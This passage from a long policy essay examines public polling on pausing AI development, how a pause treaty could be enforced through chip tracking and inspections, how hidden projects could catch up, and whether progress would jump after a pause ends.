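President Trump does not mention that chance in his public remarks. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September 2026, according to Roll Call. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he told the United Nations his government would encourage the technology and "not rein it in". He was using "superintelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so he may not have meant the systems that the bill would ban. If applied to those systems, his claim has the same gap as Carla's reasoning, because the winner benefits only if it can control what it has built, and a pause protects people only if it holds.

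Carlsmith gives hypothetical figures for a race between two countries to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country wins, 60% if the rival wins, and 10% if neither rushes. On those numbers, winning the race is better than losing it, but the winner still faces five times the risk it would have faced if both countries had gone slowly.

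## Do people who support a pause expect it to work?

The people who drafted the AI treaty had to think about how a pause could fail, but people answering a poll have a few seconds and usually see no mention of failure. In 2026, pollsters asked thousands of people in the United States, Canada and Europe whether AI development should slow down, pause or stop, and many wanted at least one of the three. But none of the questions described below was about how much danger would remain afterwards. The only evidence of what people expect is indirect, and comes from how their answers change when a pollster rewords the question, offers an alternative or mentions a drawback.

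### How many people want AI to slow down, pause or stop

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. Depending on the poll, 55% to 77% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast or wanted companies to slow down or stop.

The highest and lowest figures both came from September. Quinnipiac University asked which of four statements came closest to the respondent's thinking. The first was that AI companies in the US "should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and the second replaced "stop" with "slow down". The other two favored the current pace or a faster one. CBS News and YouGov asked what American companies should do "with regard to the speed of A.I. research and development". Respondents could again choose to stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up, but the poll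 didn't mention safety or when a stop would end.

The research firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico. Irtafax (2026) reported that support for a pause ranged from 45.1% to 50.8%, and support for continuing from 30.6% to 39.8%. The American figures below come from The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). A fourth pollster, Data for Progress, asked about the Sanders–Casar bill. Common Dreams reported the results but did not print the question.

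| Poll (September 2026) | Sample | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 US adults | Stop or slow down until safety can be evaluated; current pace; faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% current pace, 5% faster |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 US adults | Stop; slow down; current pace; speed up | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% current pace, 7% speed up |
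| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September (US results) | 2,064 US adults | Pause to reduce risks; continue for further benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Data for Progress, published in September | Over 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose the Sanders–Casar bill | 68% support, 25% oppose |

Most Americans wanted slower AI development well before 2026. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, 72% preferred to slow development and 8% to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. That 72% falls between the CBS and Quinnipiac totals for stopping or slowing, so the polls show no clear rise since then. Pollsters have changed their questions so often that a moderate rise or fall would be hard to see.

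### Questions with success built in

CBS and Quinnipiac interviewed people about a week apart, yet 12% chose "stop" in the CBS poll and 30% in the Quinnipiac poll, while support for the current pace was 37% and 14%, respectively. News during that week might explain part of the difference, but the wording probably explains more. Quinnipiac offered the option of stopping "powerful AI systems" until a stated purpose was met. The CBS option was to stop all AI research and development with no stated end, which is a broader ban than any of the seven proposals from 2023 to 2026.

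Quinnipiac's phrase "until their safety can be evaluated" also makes a pause sound more useful. It suggests that companies will stop, that somebody will work out how to test the systems, and that development will resume only then. A hurried reader could easily take it to mean "until they are safe" and miss that an evaluation could find the systems unsafe, or that the phrase covers only companies in the US.

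The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that 64% of American adults wanted what its survey described as an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until the technology is proven to be safe. A pause on those terms cannot end while the technology is still dangerous, so a respondent who takes the question literally has no reason to worry about what happens afterwards. If that person says that a pause would leave little risk, they are partly repeating what the pollster told them. But they would still be overlooking secret development and development in countries that never paused.

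Politico's poll offered a more modest choice. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on the poll, respondents could agree either that AI is already good enough and further development should pause to reduce risks, or that development should continue for significant benefits. Reducing risks could still leave a good deal of risk, though the pollster assumed that a pause would help. The pause option also joins two opinions, and a person who is happy with today's chatbots might pick it without thinking much about risk.

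Republicans' answers show how little a single percentage can mean. In the CBS poll, 41% of them wanted companies to slow down or stop. In the Data for Progress poll, 63% supported the Sanders–Casar bill, even though it would ban superintelligence permanently. If people had settled views about the pace of AI, they probably wouldn't support the stricter measure more. Some of the gap may come from comparing all adults with likely voters, and some from people's tendency to agree with a proposal when the only other choice is to oppose it. The bill also includes a regulator and rules, which may be what some of its supporters wanted.

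### Why more people chose slowing than stopping

More people chose "slow down" than "stop" in both polls, by 47% to 30% in Quinnipiac's and by 43% to 12% in CBS's. If most people just wanted the risk gone, "stop" should have been the more popular answer. The results are therefore weak evidence against the idea that people support restraint because they want zero risk.

This result is only weak evidence because stopping AI development means giving up more than slowing it does. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) attributes the result to two widespread beliefs, that the United States must develop AI faster than China and that AI can lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. A person could strongly prefer to eliminate the risk and still think that stopping would mean giving up too much.

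Suppose Bill thinks that stopping would cut the risk from 10% to zero and slowing would cut it to 4%. He values each percentage point removed at one unit and places some extra value on reaching zero. He thinks stopping would do seven units of harm, through lost medicines and lost ground to China, and slowing would do one. Without the extra value, stopping is worth 10 − 7 = 3 units to him and slowing is worth 6 − 1 = 5, so he will choose to slow down unless the extra value is above two units. If he answers "slow down", we can infer only that the extra value is no more than two units. And if he thought stopping would do four units of harm, he would choose "stop" even if he placed no extra value on reaching zero.

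Bill's premium also matters only if he thinks stopping would bring the risk to zero. A respondent who expects Chinese companies to carry on may see "stop" and "slow down" as two partial measures, one with greater drawbacks than the other. Zero-risk bias wouldn't lead that person to prefer either. Others may have picked "slow down" because it was the moderate option between two extremes. A pollster would need to know what drawbacks and remaining risk people had in mind before drawing strong conclusions from the split.

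### What happens when standards are an option

The AI Policy Institute came closer to testing whether people prefer to eliminate the risk when it asked voters to choose between a ban and a partial measure. In its June poll of 1,007 likely voters, reported in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 66% preferred mandatory safety and security standards and 21% preferred a ban on more powerful systems. Voters also preferred standards to no regulation, by 78% to 8%.

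Many more people choose a ban when the only alternative is no regulation. In January 2025 the institute asked 1,228 people to choose between banning more powerful AI and having no regulation, and 48% chose the ban and 18% no regulation, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. Many people who accept a ban therefore seem to want some protection and to be content with less than a complete ban.

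This is better evidence against a widespread zero-risk bias than the stop-or-slow split, since one option was a prohibition and the other was regulation of the kind Bill turned down. But the two options still had unequal drawbacks, and a voter who heard "safety standards" might have assumed that systems meeting them would be safe. That voter would also be choosing what they thought was zero risk, with fewer drawbacks, and making the same mistake about standards that Ann made about a pause.

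The institute advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. Its director, Daniel Colson, told TIME in 2024 that the public did not see stopping AI as an option and wanted a third way between a halt and free rein for industry. Because the institute favours this middle course, it may write questions that make it attractive. But a pollster who wanted to inflate support for a ban would be unlikely to offer mandatory standards as an alternative.

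The 66% for standards and the 68% for the Sanders–Casar bill also conflict less than they seem to. The bill's pause would end once a regulator had rules in place, so someone who wants standards could support the pause as a way to get them. The permanent part of the bill covers superintelligence, whereas the institute asked about any more powerful system.

### Paying for a pause by falling behind

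Large majorities of Americans put AI safety ahead of staying ahead of other countries. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 73% said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters favored a careful approach and 2 in 10 favored rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

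Answers like these don't show how far people would let their country fall behind, because they can say that safety matters more without accepting any loss. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 81% put safety before staying in front, and 69% said it was important to keep competing with China, according to El Balad's Arabic-language report *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. These figures add up to 150%, so at least half of the respondents must have said both. They may believe that a careful country can still win, or they may not have considered that a pause could force a choice between safety and competing.

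In an AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The poll asked about each priority separately, so again respondents didn't have to give up any of one to get more of the other.

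Politico's pollsters asked whether it was acceptable for a country to fall behind others if that meant developing AI more responsibly. Digi24 reports that majorities in several of the six countries polled said yes. Americans were split, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), even though 63% of them saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Nearly half of Donald Trump's 2024 voters thought the United States should not fall behind even if keeping its lead meant taking risks. Trump voters overall had favored a pause by 44% to 40% when the question did not mention other countries.

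The evidence suggests that many Americans take account of displacement once somebody mentions it. It doesn't show how many would then stop supporting a pause, because Politico asked about falling behind as a separate question. Someone could dislike falling behind and still want a pause after considering both. Others might object to falling behind out of national pride, with no view about whether Chinese developers would be less careful.

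A harder test is whether Americans would want their own companies to pause alone. Krueger writes that most Americans, "including 70 percent of Democrats", support such a pause until Congress acts. Krueger's article links to a CNBC news report from October but doesn't name the pollster, quote the question or give the figure for all Americans. Without the original question, we can't know whether the respondents had China in mind, so the claim adds little for now.

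The CBS and Quinnipiac questions concern only American companies. If we take the answers literally, the 77% in Quinnipiac's poll support American restraint whatever China does, a policy that most organised advocates of a pause say they don't want. It seems more likely that many respondents never considered who else was building AI. Carla's error looks similar, since she judges the pause as if everyone had stopped.

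### What people's other answers reveal

In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, more than half of adults expected somebody to build superhuman AI and 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI, so more than 14% must have held both views. These people might think that a pause would fail, that governments will never adopt one, or that developers will build superhuman AI safely after it ends. To find out, the institute would have had to ask what people expected to happen if governments adopted the pause.

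Politico's poll has the same ambiguity. Among American adults, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. Since 48% wanted a pause, at least 15% saw at least a moderate risk of extinction and did not choose a pause. Some of them may doubt that a pause would work. Others may think the benefits of AI are worth the risk, or may not have known what to choose, since 22% of respondents said they didn't know.

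Many respondents probably hold no firm expectation. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. In that poll, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI as a priority. In September, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that AI came last of 13 issues in a poll of 1,502 registered voters.

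People who had thought hard about a likely extinction would presumably rank it above the price of petrol. If they haven't thought hard about the danger, it would be surprising if they had worked out how much of it a pause would remove. Many may form an opinion only when a pollster asks, based on whatever the question mentions, which would also explain why the wording matters so much. This makes Carla's error a more plausible explanation of poll results than Bill's, though nobody can establish that from questions that omit the remaining risk. None of these major polls shows whether supporters expect a pause to work, though other surveys may have asked about compliance or evasion.

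### An experiment that would separate the three errors

A survey experiment could tell Ann, Bill and Carla apart by changing one piece of information at a time. Researchers would randomly assign each participant one of four descriptions and ask everyone to choose between a pause and a strict licensing system that cost the same.

The first description, like an ordinary poll question, has no figures. In the other three, participants read that the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next 30 years is 10% without a new measure and that licensing would certainly cut it to 4%. The table below shows what they read about the pause in each description, and its last three columns show the choice that each error predicts.

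| Description of the pause | Ann | Bill | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No figures | Pause | Pause | Pause |
| 2. Even chance of holding; the risk is zero if it holds and 10% if it fails | Licensing | Pause | Pause |
| 3. Same as 2, plus the overall risk of 5% | Licensing | Pause | Licensing |
| 4. Even chance of working well or badly; the risk is 2% or 8%, and 5% overall | Licensing | Licensing | Licensing |

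Ann gives up the pause at the second description, when the researchers tell her the odds that it will work, because her only mistake was to think it certainly would. Carla reads the same odds but keeps comparing licensing with a pause that holds. She changes her mind when the third description shows a total risk of 5% for the pause and 4% for licensing. Bill sees those totals and still chooses the pause because it offers a chance of complete safety. The fourth description removes that chance but leaves the pause's total risk unchanged. If Bill then switches to licensing, the chance of zero risk was what attracted him. Someone who kept choosing the pause because its best case of 2% is lower than licensing's 4% would have a more general preference for the best case.

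Suppose 70% of participants choose the pause under the first description, 60% under the second, 45% under the third and 38% under the fourth. The 15-point drop between the second and third would be the estimate for Carla's error, and the seven-point drop between the third and fourth would be the estimate for Bill's. The first drop, of ten points, is harder to interpret because it would include people like Ann as well as people who had reasonable grounds for expecting a pause to do better, or licensing to do worse, than the researchers' figures. To separate them, the researchers could ask participants given the first description for their own risk estimates after they had chosen.

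The remaining 38% would have some other reason. Perhaps they think companies have no right to build such systems, or don't believe the figures. A second set of four groups could see the policies swapped, so that licensing has the uncertain outcomes and the pause certainly leaves 4%. A person who follows the totals would now choose the pause. Bill would choose licensing, and so would Carla if she saw only the separate odds. People who chose the pause in both versions would be attached to the pause itself. The swap would also reveal Carla's error among supporters of licensing.

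A large pollster could run such an experiment. Researchers need about 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level. Eight groups would require about 3,200 people, slightly more than the number of voters in the poll that Jain discusses. Detecting Bill's seven-point difference would take nearly 800 people per group, or about 6,400 in all.

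A pollster with less money could start by adding a sentence to Quinnipiac's question. Half of the respondents would see the original, and the other half would also read that some developers might continue in secret or in other countries. If the share choosing "stop" or "slow down" stayed near 77%, most supporters either had already taken evasion into account or didn't care about it. A large drop would suggest that they hadn't considered it, unless they took the sentence as a hint that the pollster disapproved of a pause. To check for that, the pollster could add a third group, who would read an equally discouraging sentence about something else, such as the cost to taxpayers of enforcing a pause.

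## How much AI development could escape a pause?

The threat secret AI development poses to a pause depends mainly on the size of the project. A government would struggle to hide a training run as large as the ones behind today's best models, but it might easily hide one a thousandth of the size. As methods improve, a run that size can produce a more capable system, so a pause becomes harder to enforce the longer it lasts.

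A developer could evade a pause by running a secret data centre or by misusing chips that inspectors already know about. It could also break the rules openly and hope to finish before other governments reacted. Countries that never join are a separate problem because the rules don't bind them.

### Why enforcement centres on chips

Anyone can copy an algorithm onto a memory stick, but somebody has to make, ship, house, power and cool AI chips, and a developer needs thousands of them to train an advanced model. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that governments can deny people access to advanced chips, and that the number of operations chips perform is a measurable proxy for a model's likely capability.

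Very few companies can make these chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing the circuits. Each shipment fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, the researchers behind the hardwired pause write in Mint. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), an analysis of how governments could enforce an AI agreement. A technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to copy the whole supply chain, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

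The sites that train leading models are also very large. William Fithian, the statistician who worked on the hardwired pause, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. Researchers often measure such sites in H100-equivalents, a unit named after an Nvidia chip that cost around $30,000 in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts. At that rate, a site with 100,000 of them would draw about 100 megawatts, roughly as much as 80,000 American homes use.

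These advantages may not last. Ansari warns that the few manufacturers through which governments can control chips are losing their dominance of the industry. Some of the tools that governments would want for controlling chips are also years away.

### How inspectors would check an agreement

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs: finding existing chips, tracking new ones, and preventing misuse of the chips inspectors know about.

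Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the search for existing chips would start by requiring owners to report them. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this limit wouldn't affect home computers. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so intelligence agencies would look for undeclared sites using sales records, electricity use, informants and inspections at short notice.

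*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) compares this kind of system to income tax. The law defines what people owe, employers withhold some of it before employees can spend it, and auditors check returns afterwards. Each part would be much weaker without the others.

New chips are easier to track because inspectors could record each one from manufacture to installation. Governments could halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today because nobody could currently build a secret factory capable of making frontier AI chips, though that may change if dangerous training becomes possible with less advanced ones.

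Inside a monitored facility, the rules depend on how many operations a training run uses. The draft treaty's ban starts at 10²⁴ operations, the lowest limit among the four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. The highest is 10²⁷, a thousand times as large. Inspectors could check compliance by watching the site through tamper-proof cameras, measuring power and network traffic, and rerunning a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they still had doubts, they could cut off the power.

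Many proposals would eventually move some of this checking into the chip, which could count its own operations or refuse to work without a valid licence. Ansari rates 20 hardware measures, including simple ones such as cloud billing records. The measures a treaty would need most are the least developed. For example, chips that meter their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to become widespread, for a total of about five and a half to eight years.

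The hardwired pause also needs new chips that can run models but not train them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, rated such inference-only chips as moderately feasible within one to four years. It cautioned that people could probably adapt some of today's inference chips for training without much effort, so manufacturers would have to deliberately make new designs bad at training. In discussing how one country could verify another's safety tests, MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a guide to verification methods, warns that existing chips may not be secure against well-resourced states.

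A treaty signed soon would therefore depend more on people than on sophisticated chips. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access at first. They would also restrict research into better training methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do that research, so governments could interview many of them and protect those who report violations. The research restrictions may be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because a researcher can have a good idea and write it down without using any chips.

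Finding a violation doesn't stop it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that export checks need investigators and penalties behind them. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and, if those failed, would let governments disrupt a rogue project. They admit there might not be much time. Their proposed treaty allows existing chips to keep running approved models, so a country that abandoned the agreement would already have the hardware it needed.

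### What inspectors could miss

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites are the problem most likely to defeat an agreement. Inspectors can monitor each known chip however low the legal limit is, but small sites are hard to find because they look like ordinary buildings. The table gives their assessment for sites of different sizes. The last column is a rough calculation of how long each site would take to reach the draft treaty's limit, assuming each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the chip's rated speed.

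| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Prospects of detection if nobody tries to hide the site | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very good | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Good, mainly by satellite | 3 days |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Much weaker; the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's | 1 month |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Poor; the site fits in a shipping container | 10 months |

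Even the smallest of these sites could break the treaty's limit within a year. But a model trained with 10²⁴ operations today would be well behind the leading models. On the same assumption about speed, GPT-6 Astra's training took roughly 500 times as many operations, or more if its chips were faster than H100s. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave a safety margin, because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. A small breach would use up some of that margin but would not be a catastrophe in itself.

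The evidence behind the 10,000 figure is thin. It comes from one public analysis of satellite images, which identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may be much better at finding data centres. But the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten say they cannot rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

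Electricity records have a similar limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. Inspectors could visit that many, but between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use power on that scale. Ansari notes that no published study has measured how often power monitoring would wrongly flag other computing as AI training.

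Misuse of known chips is easier to catch, but detection still isn't certain. According to Ansari, software that examines power use and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in facilities whose operators were cooperating. Researchers haven't systematically tested it against operators who want to fool it.

In *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), a short summary of their work, Koopmanschap and Barten write that a pause seems enforceable as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. By that standard, a pause on training at Astra's scale looks enforceable now. Whether it would still be enforceable five years later depends on how fast the number of H100-equivalents needed for a dangerous run falls.

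### Can governments find 99.9% of the chips?

Krueger estimates that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of existing AI chips, which is the most optimistic published claim about leakage. His article doesn't show how his team reached that figure, but it can be roughly checked against other data.

The research organisation Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. If Krueger is right, all the world's secret projects together would have less than a thousandth of that number, which is about 20,000 of today's chips. At $30,000 each, 20,000 chips would cost $600 million.

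Public research falls far short of that coverage. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers 15% of the chips, and its ownership records cover 15.7 million, or 78%. Koopmanschap and Barten expect somebody could trace much of the remainder, but still leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. That is about 5% of the total, and 50 times as many as Krueger's figure allows.

Krueger could reply that governments, unlike Epoch, would have the power to demand records. Fithian argues that the records are good because chips are expensive and businesses declare the purchases to reduce their taxes. Tax records should work well for tracking companies' chips, but less well for tracking chips that a government is hiding, since that government also controls the tax office. The researchers behind the hardwired pause assume that the United States and China both want one. If both were sincere,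 99.9% might be achievable, but there is much less reason to expect it if one of them signed the agreement intending to cheat. The researchers themselves say in Mint that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently comprehensive census of chips.

Smugglers have also moved large numbers of advanced AI chips to China and Russia despite US export restrictions. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024. Its central estimate was 140,000, seven times the number that Krueger's figure would leave uncontrolled. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes one deal, first reported by Bloomberg, in which more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million went to Russia through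 an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months.

These figures reflect weaknesses in current controls more than they predict how well a treaty would work. According to an expert quoted in AI Frontiers, the American agency responsible can't reliably tell where a chip goes after its first export. A treaty would track every new chip to its destination. Many of the smuggled chips that reached China are also presumably in ordinary data centres rather than hidden, and China would have to declare them if it joined a pause. But because of smuggling, official sales records already fail to show where many chips are, which makes it harder to check whether a declaration is complete.

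Even if Krueger's figure is right, a pause would not necessarily remove 99.9% of the danger. Astra's training used more than 100,000 chips. The 20,000 chips that might escape are a thousandth of the world's supply, but up to a fifth of the number needed for that run. Someone who hears that governments could control "99.9% of chips" may think that almost no danger remains, much as the students in the vaccine experiment responded to complete protection against one of two strains.

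The fifth is close to a worst case, since it assumes that one developer has all the missing chips and that they are as good as the ones OpenAI used. If hundreds of owners had a few dozen each, none of them could train anything comparable. Matching Astra also wouldn't be enough to move the field forward. The researchers behind the hardwired pause estimate that training a model significantly beyond it would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. If it took 400,000 chips, 20,000 would be 5% of the requirement.

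### How a small project catches up

Suppose a leading company stops training on the day a pause begins, while a secret project carries on with a fraction *s* of the compute that went into the leader's last model. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every *T* months, the project can match that model after *t* months, where

t = T × log₂(1/s)

A project with a tenth of the leader's compute needs its methods to become ten times as efficient to catch up, which means halving the compute required about 3.3 times. If each halving takes eight months, the project catches up in about 2.2 years. A project with 1% of the compute needs twice as many halvings and catches up in about 4.4 years.

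Halving every eight months means the required compute falls to about a third each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use. Some newer estimates have it falling to about a sixth each year. A pause might make the fall much slower than either rate, because investors would have less reason to fund research and a treaty might restrict it. The table shows how many years a project would need to catch up. It includes a project with a fifth of the leader's compute, as in the worst case for Krueger's missing chips.

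| How fast the required compute falls | 20% of the leader's compute | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold each year | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Halves every 8 months | 1.5 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Halves every 16 months | 3.1 | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| Halves every 2 years | 4.6 | 6.6 | 13.3 |

The catch-up time depends more on the pace of research than on the number of hidden chips. If inspectors found nine-tenths of a project's chips, reducing its share from 10% to 1%, the project would take twice as long to catch up. Halving the pace of research would also double the time, even if inspectors found no chips. This is the strongest argument for the treaty's restrictions on research, which Scher and colleagues themselves describe as normally a bad idea.

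Without those restrictions, a fixed limit on training would also stop holding back developers who obeyed it. Astra's training took roughly 500 times the treaty's limit, so the compute needed to match it would have to halve about nine times to fit within the limit. If it halved every eight months, that would take six years, and at the sixfold rate it would take three and a half. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts should lower the limit regularly, guided by tests of how capable small models have become. The rule about unmonitored chips would have to tighten too. If the 16-chip allowance fell threefold each year, it would be below two chips after two years, and inspectors would soon have to check ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they don't think anyone should.

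The calculation assumes that methods improve steadily, which they may not. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, by itself reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. After a comparable discovery during a pause, a project with 10% of the leader's compute would be only about four months from catching up. Existing AI systems might also help with the research, so Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a system that can substantially automate AI development. After that point, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them.

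Other assumptions probably make the secret project look stronger than it would be. In the formula, the project benefits from every improvement as soon as it exists. But if researchers stopped publishing, the project would have to make its own discoveries with a small staff that couldn't consult outsiders. Some improvements may help only very large training runs. The project would also need good data and people who know how to run a large cluster.

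The formula also holds the project's compute fixed, but the project could obtain more chips or train for longer. A project with a tenth of the leader's chips could match the leader's five-month run by training for 50 months, even if methods never improved. In practice, it would probably wait for somewhat better methods and then train for somewhat longer, finishing sooner than if it did only one of these.

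If the leader's last model before the pause was safe enough for the public to use, a secret project that only matches it adds limited danger. The larger worry is a project that surpasses it. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, a project with 10% of the leader's compute would need about 4.4 years to build a model that would have taken ten times the leader's compute when the pause began. Nobody knows whether that would be enough for superintelligence.

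If a few per cent of AI development escapes a pause, the pause could still prevent dangerous development for several years, but probably not for decades unless research slows a great deal. A supporter who wants five years for safety work can accept more leakage than one who wants 30.

### Two earlier bans

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of its original sponsors, secretly expanded a biological weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected otherwise, but learned the programme's size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian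 president, admitted its existence in 1992.

A major power therefore broke a ban on a large scale for more than 15 years while publicly supporting it. Scher and colleagues hope that interviews and whistleblowers would expose secret AI research, but tens of thousands of Soviet employees kept quiet for years, though their government punished disclosure severely. A similar state might keep the staff of a secret AI project quiet too.

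The Soviet comparison is less relevant to a treaty with inspectors. Biological weapons work can take place in a laboratory that looks like a vaccine factory and, unlike advanced AI development, doesn't need 100,000 specialised chips from a handful of suppliers. The Soviet case is a good reason to reject an AI pause that relies on promises, but the leading proposals don't rely on them. The parallel would be closer if a dangerous model needed only a few hundred chips, because an AI laboratory would then be about as easy to disguise as a biological one.

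The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was more successful. One of these chemicals was CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam. Reported production of CFC-11 had practically ended by 2010, but in 2018 scientists led by a team at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Other researchers traced roughly half or more of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

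This case shows that an agreement can survive cheating. Independent scientists noticed the violation, other scientists located much of it, and the government responsible had enough reason to act. Advocates of a pause can fairly cite this case against the view that a single violation would prove a treaty worthless.

But CFC-11 is much easier to detect than a training run. It spreads through the whole atmosphere, so a few measuring stations can reveal that somebody is producing it, even if they can't identify the producer. A secret data centre draws power and gives off heat, but a sensor on another continent can't detect either. The harm from CFC-11 also grows with the amount released, so a few years of illegal foam production delayed the recovery of the ozone layer only slightly. The extra emissions lasted about six years before scientists reported them. A secret AI project with a tenth of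 the leader's compute would have caught up in about two years, and if a single superintelligence would be enough for a catastrophe, a violation that ended after six years might already have done all the damage it could.

The temptation to cheat would also be greater. Foam manufacturers had legal substitutes and saved only a little money by using CFC-11. A government that believed superintelligence would give it a decisive military advantage would have a much stronger motive. It would have less to gain from hiding chips if it also believed that the system would probably escape its control, but inspectors cannot convince it of that.

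## Would AI progress jump when a pause ends?

Even if nobody evades a pause, AI progress may jump when it ends. Developers would probably have more chips and better methods by then, and they could train a much larger model without first training the ones in between. A supporter who counts a two-year pause as two extra years to prepare has left out this possibility. Some opponents think the jump would be dangerous enough to make a pause worse than no pause.

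### How chips and methods pile up

Compute overhang builds up because chip factories keep running during a ban on large training runs. Companies still want chips to run their existing models, and designers keep making the chips faster. When the ban ends, a developer can put far more hardware into one training run than anyone could before. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* argues that a pause might slightly slow the search for better methods but wouldn't slow hardware progress at all, so AI would advance in "one giant jump" afterwards.

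Algorithmic overhang builds up through research that continues during a pause. A team can test a new method on a small model that the pause permits, publish the results, and wait until the pause ends to use the method on larger models. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, two years of such work makes every chip nine times as useful for training.

Which kind of overhang grows depends on what the pause covers. *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing, warns that campaigners might get only a partial pause, such as a temporary ban on large training runs with no limits on methods or chip capacity. Both kinds would then grow. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* adds that limiting one kind can enlarge another. For example, if governments stopped research into methods but let chip production continue, any method discovered later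 could run on more chips.

### Why speed could be dangerous in itself

Suppose one developer builds a powerful model in several steps over two years, and another reaches the same model in a single six-month step. The first would have time to learn how each model misbehaved, and could use a well-tested model to help examine the next. The second might face several new kinds of failure at once, in a system that is better at hiding them. Regulators and auditors would also have less time to adjust. Zach Stein-Perlman adds in *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 AI Impacts analysis, that time for safety research is most valuable near the end, when researchers have more powerful models to study.

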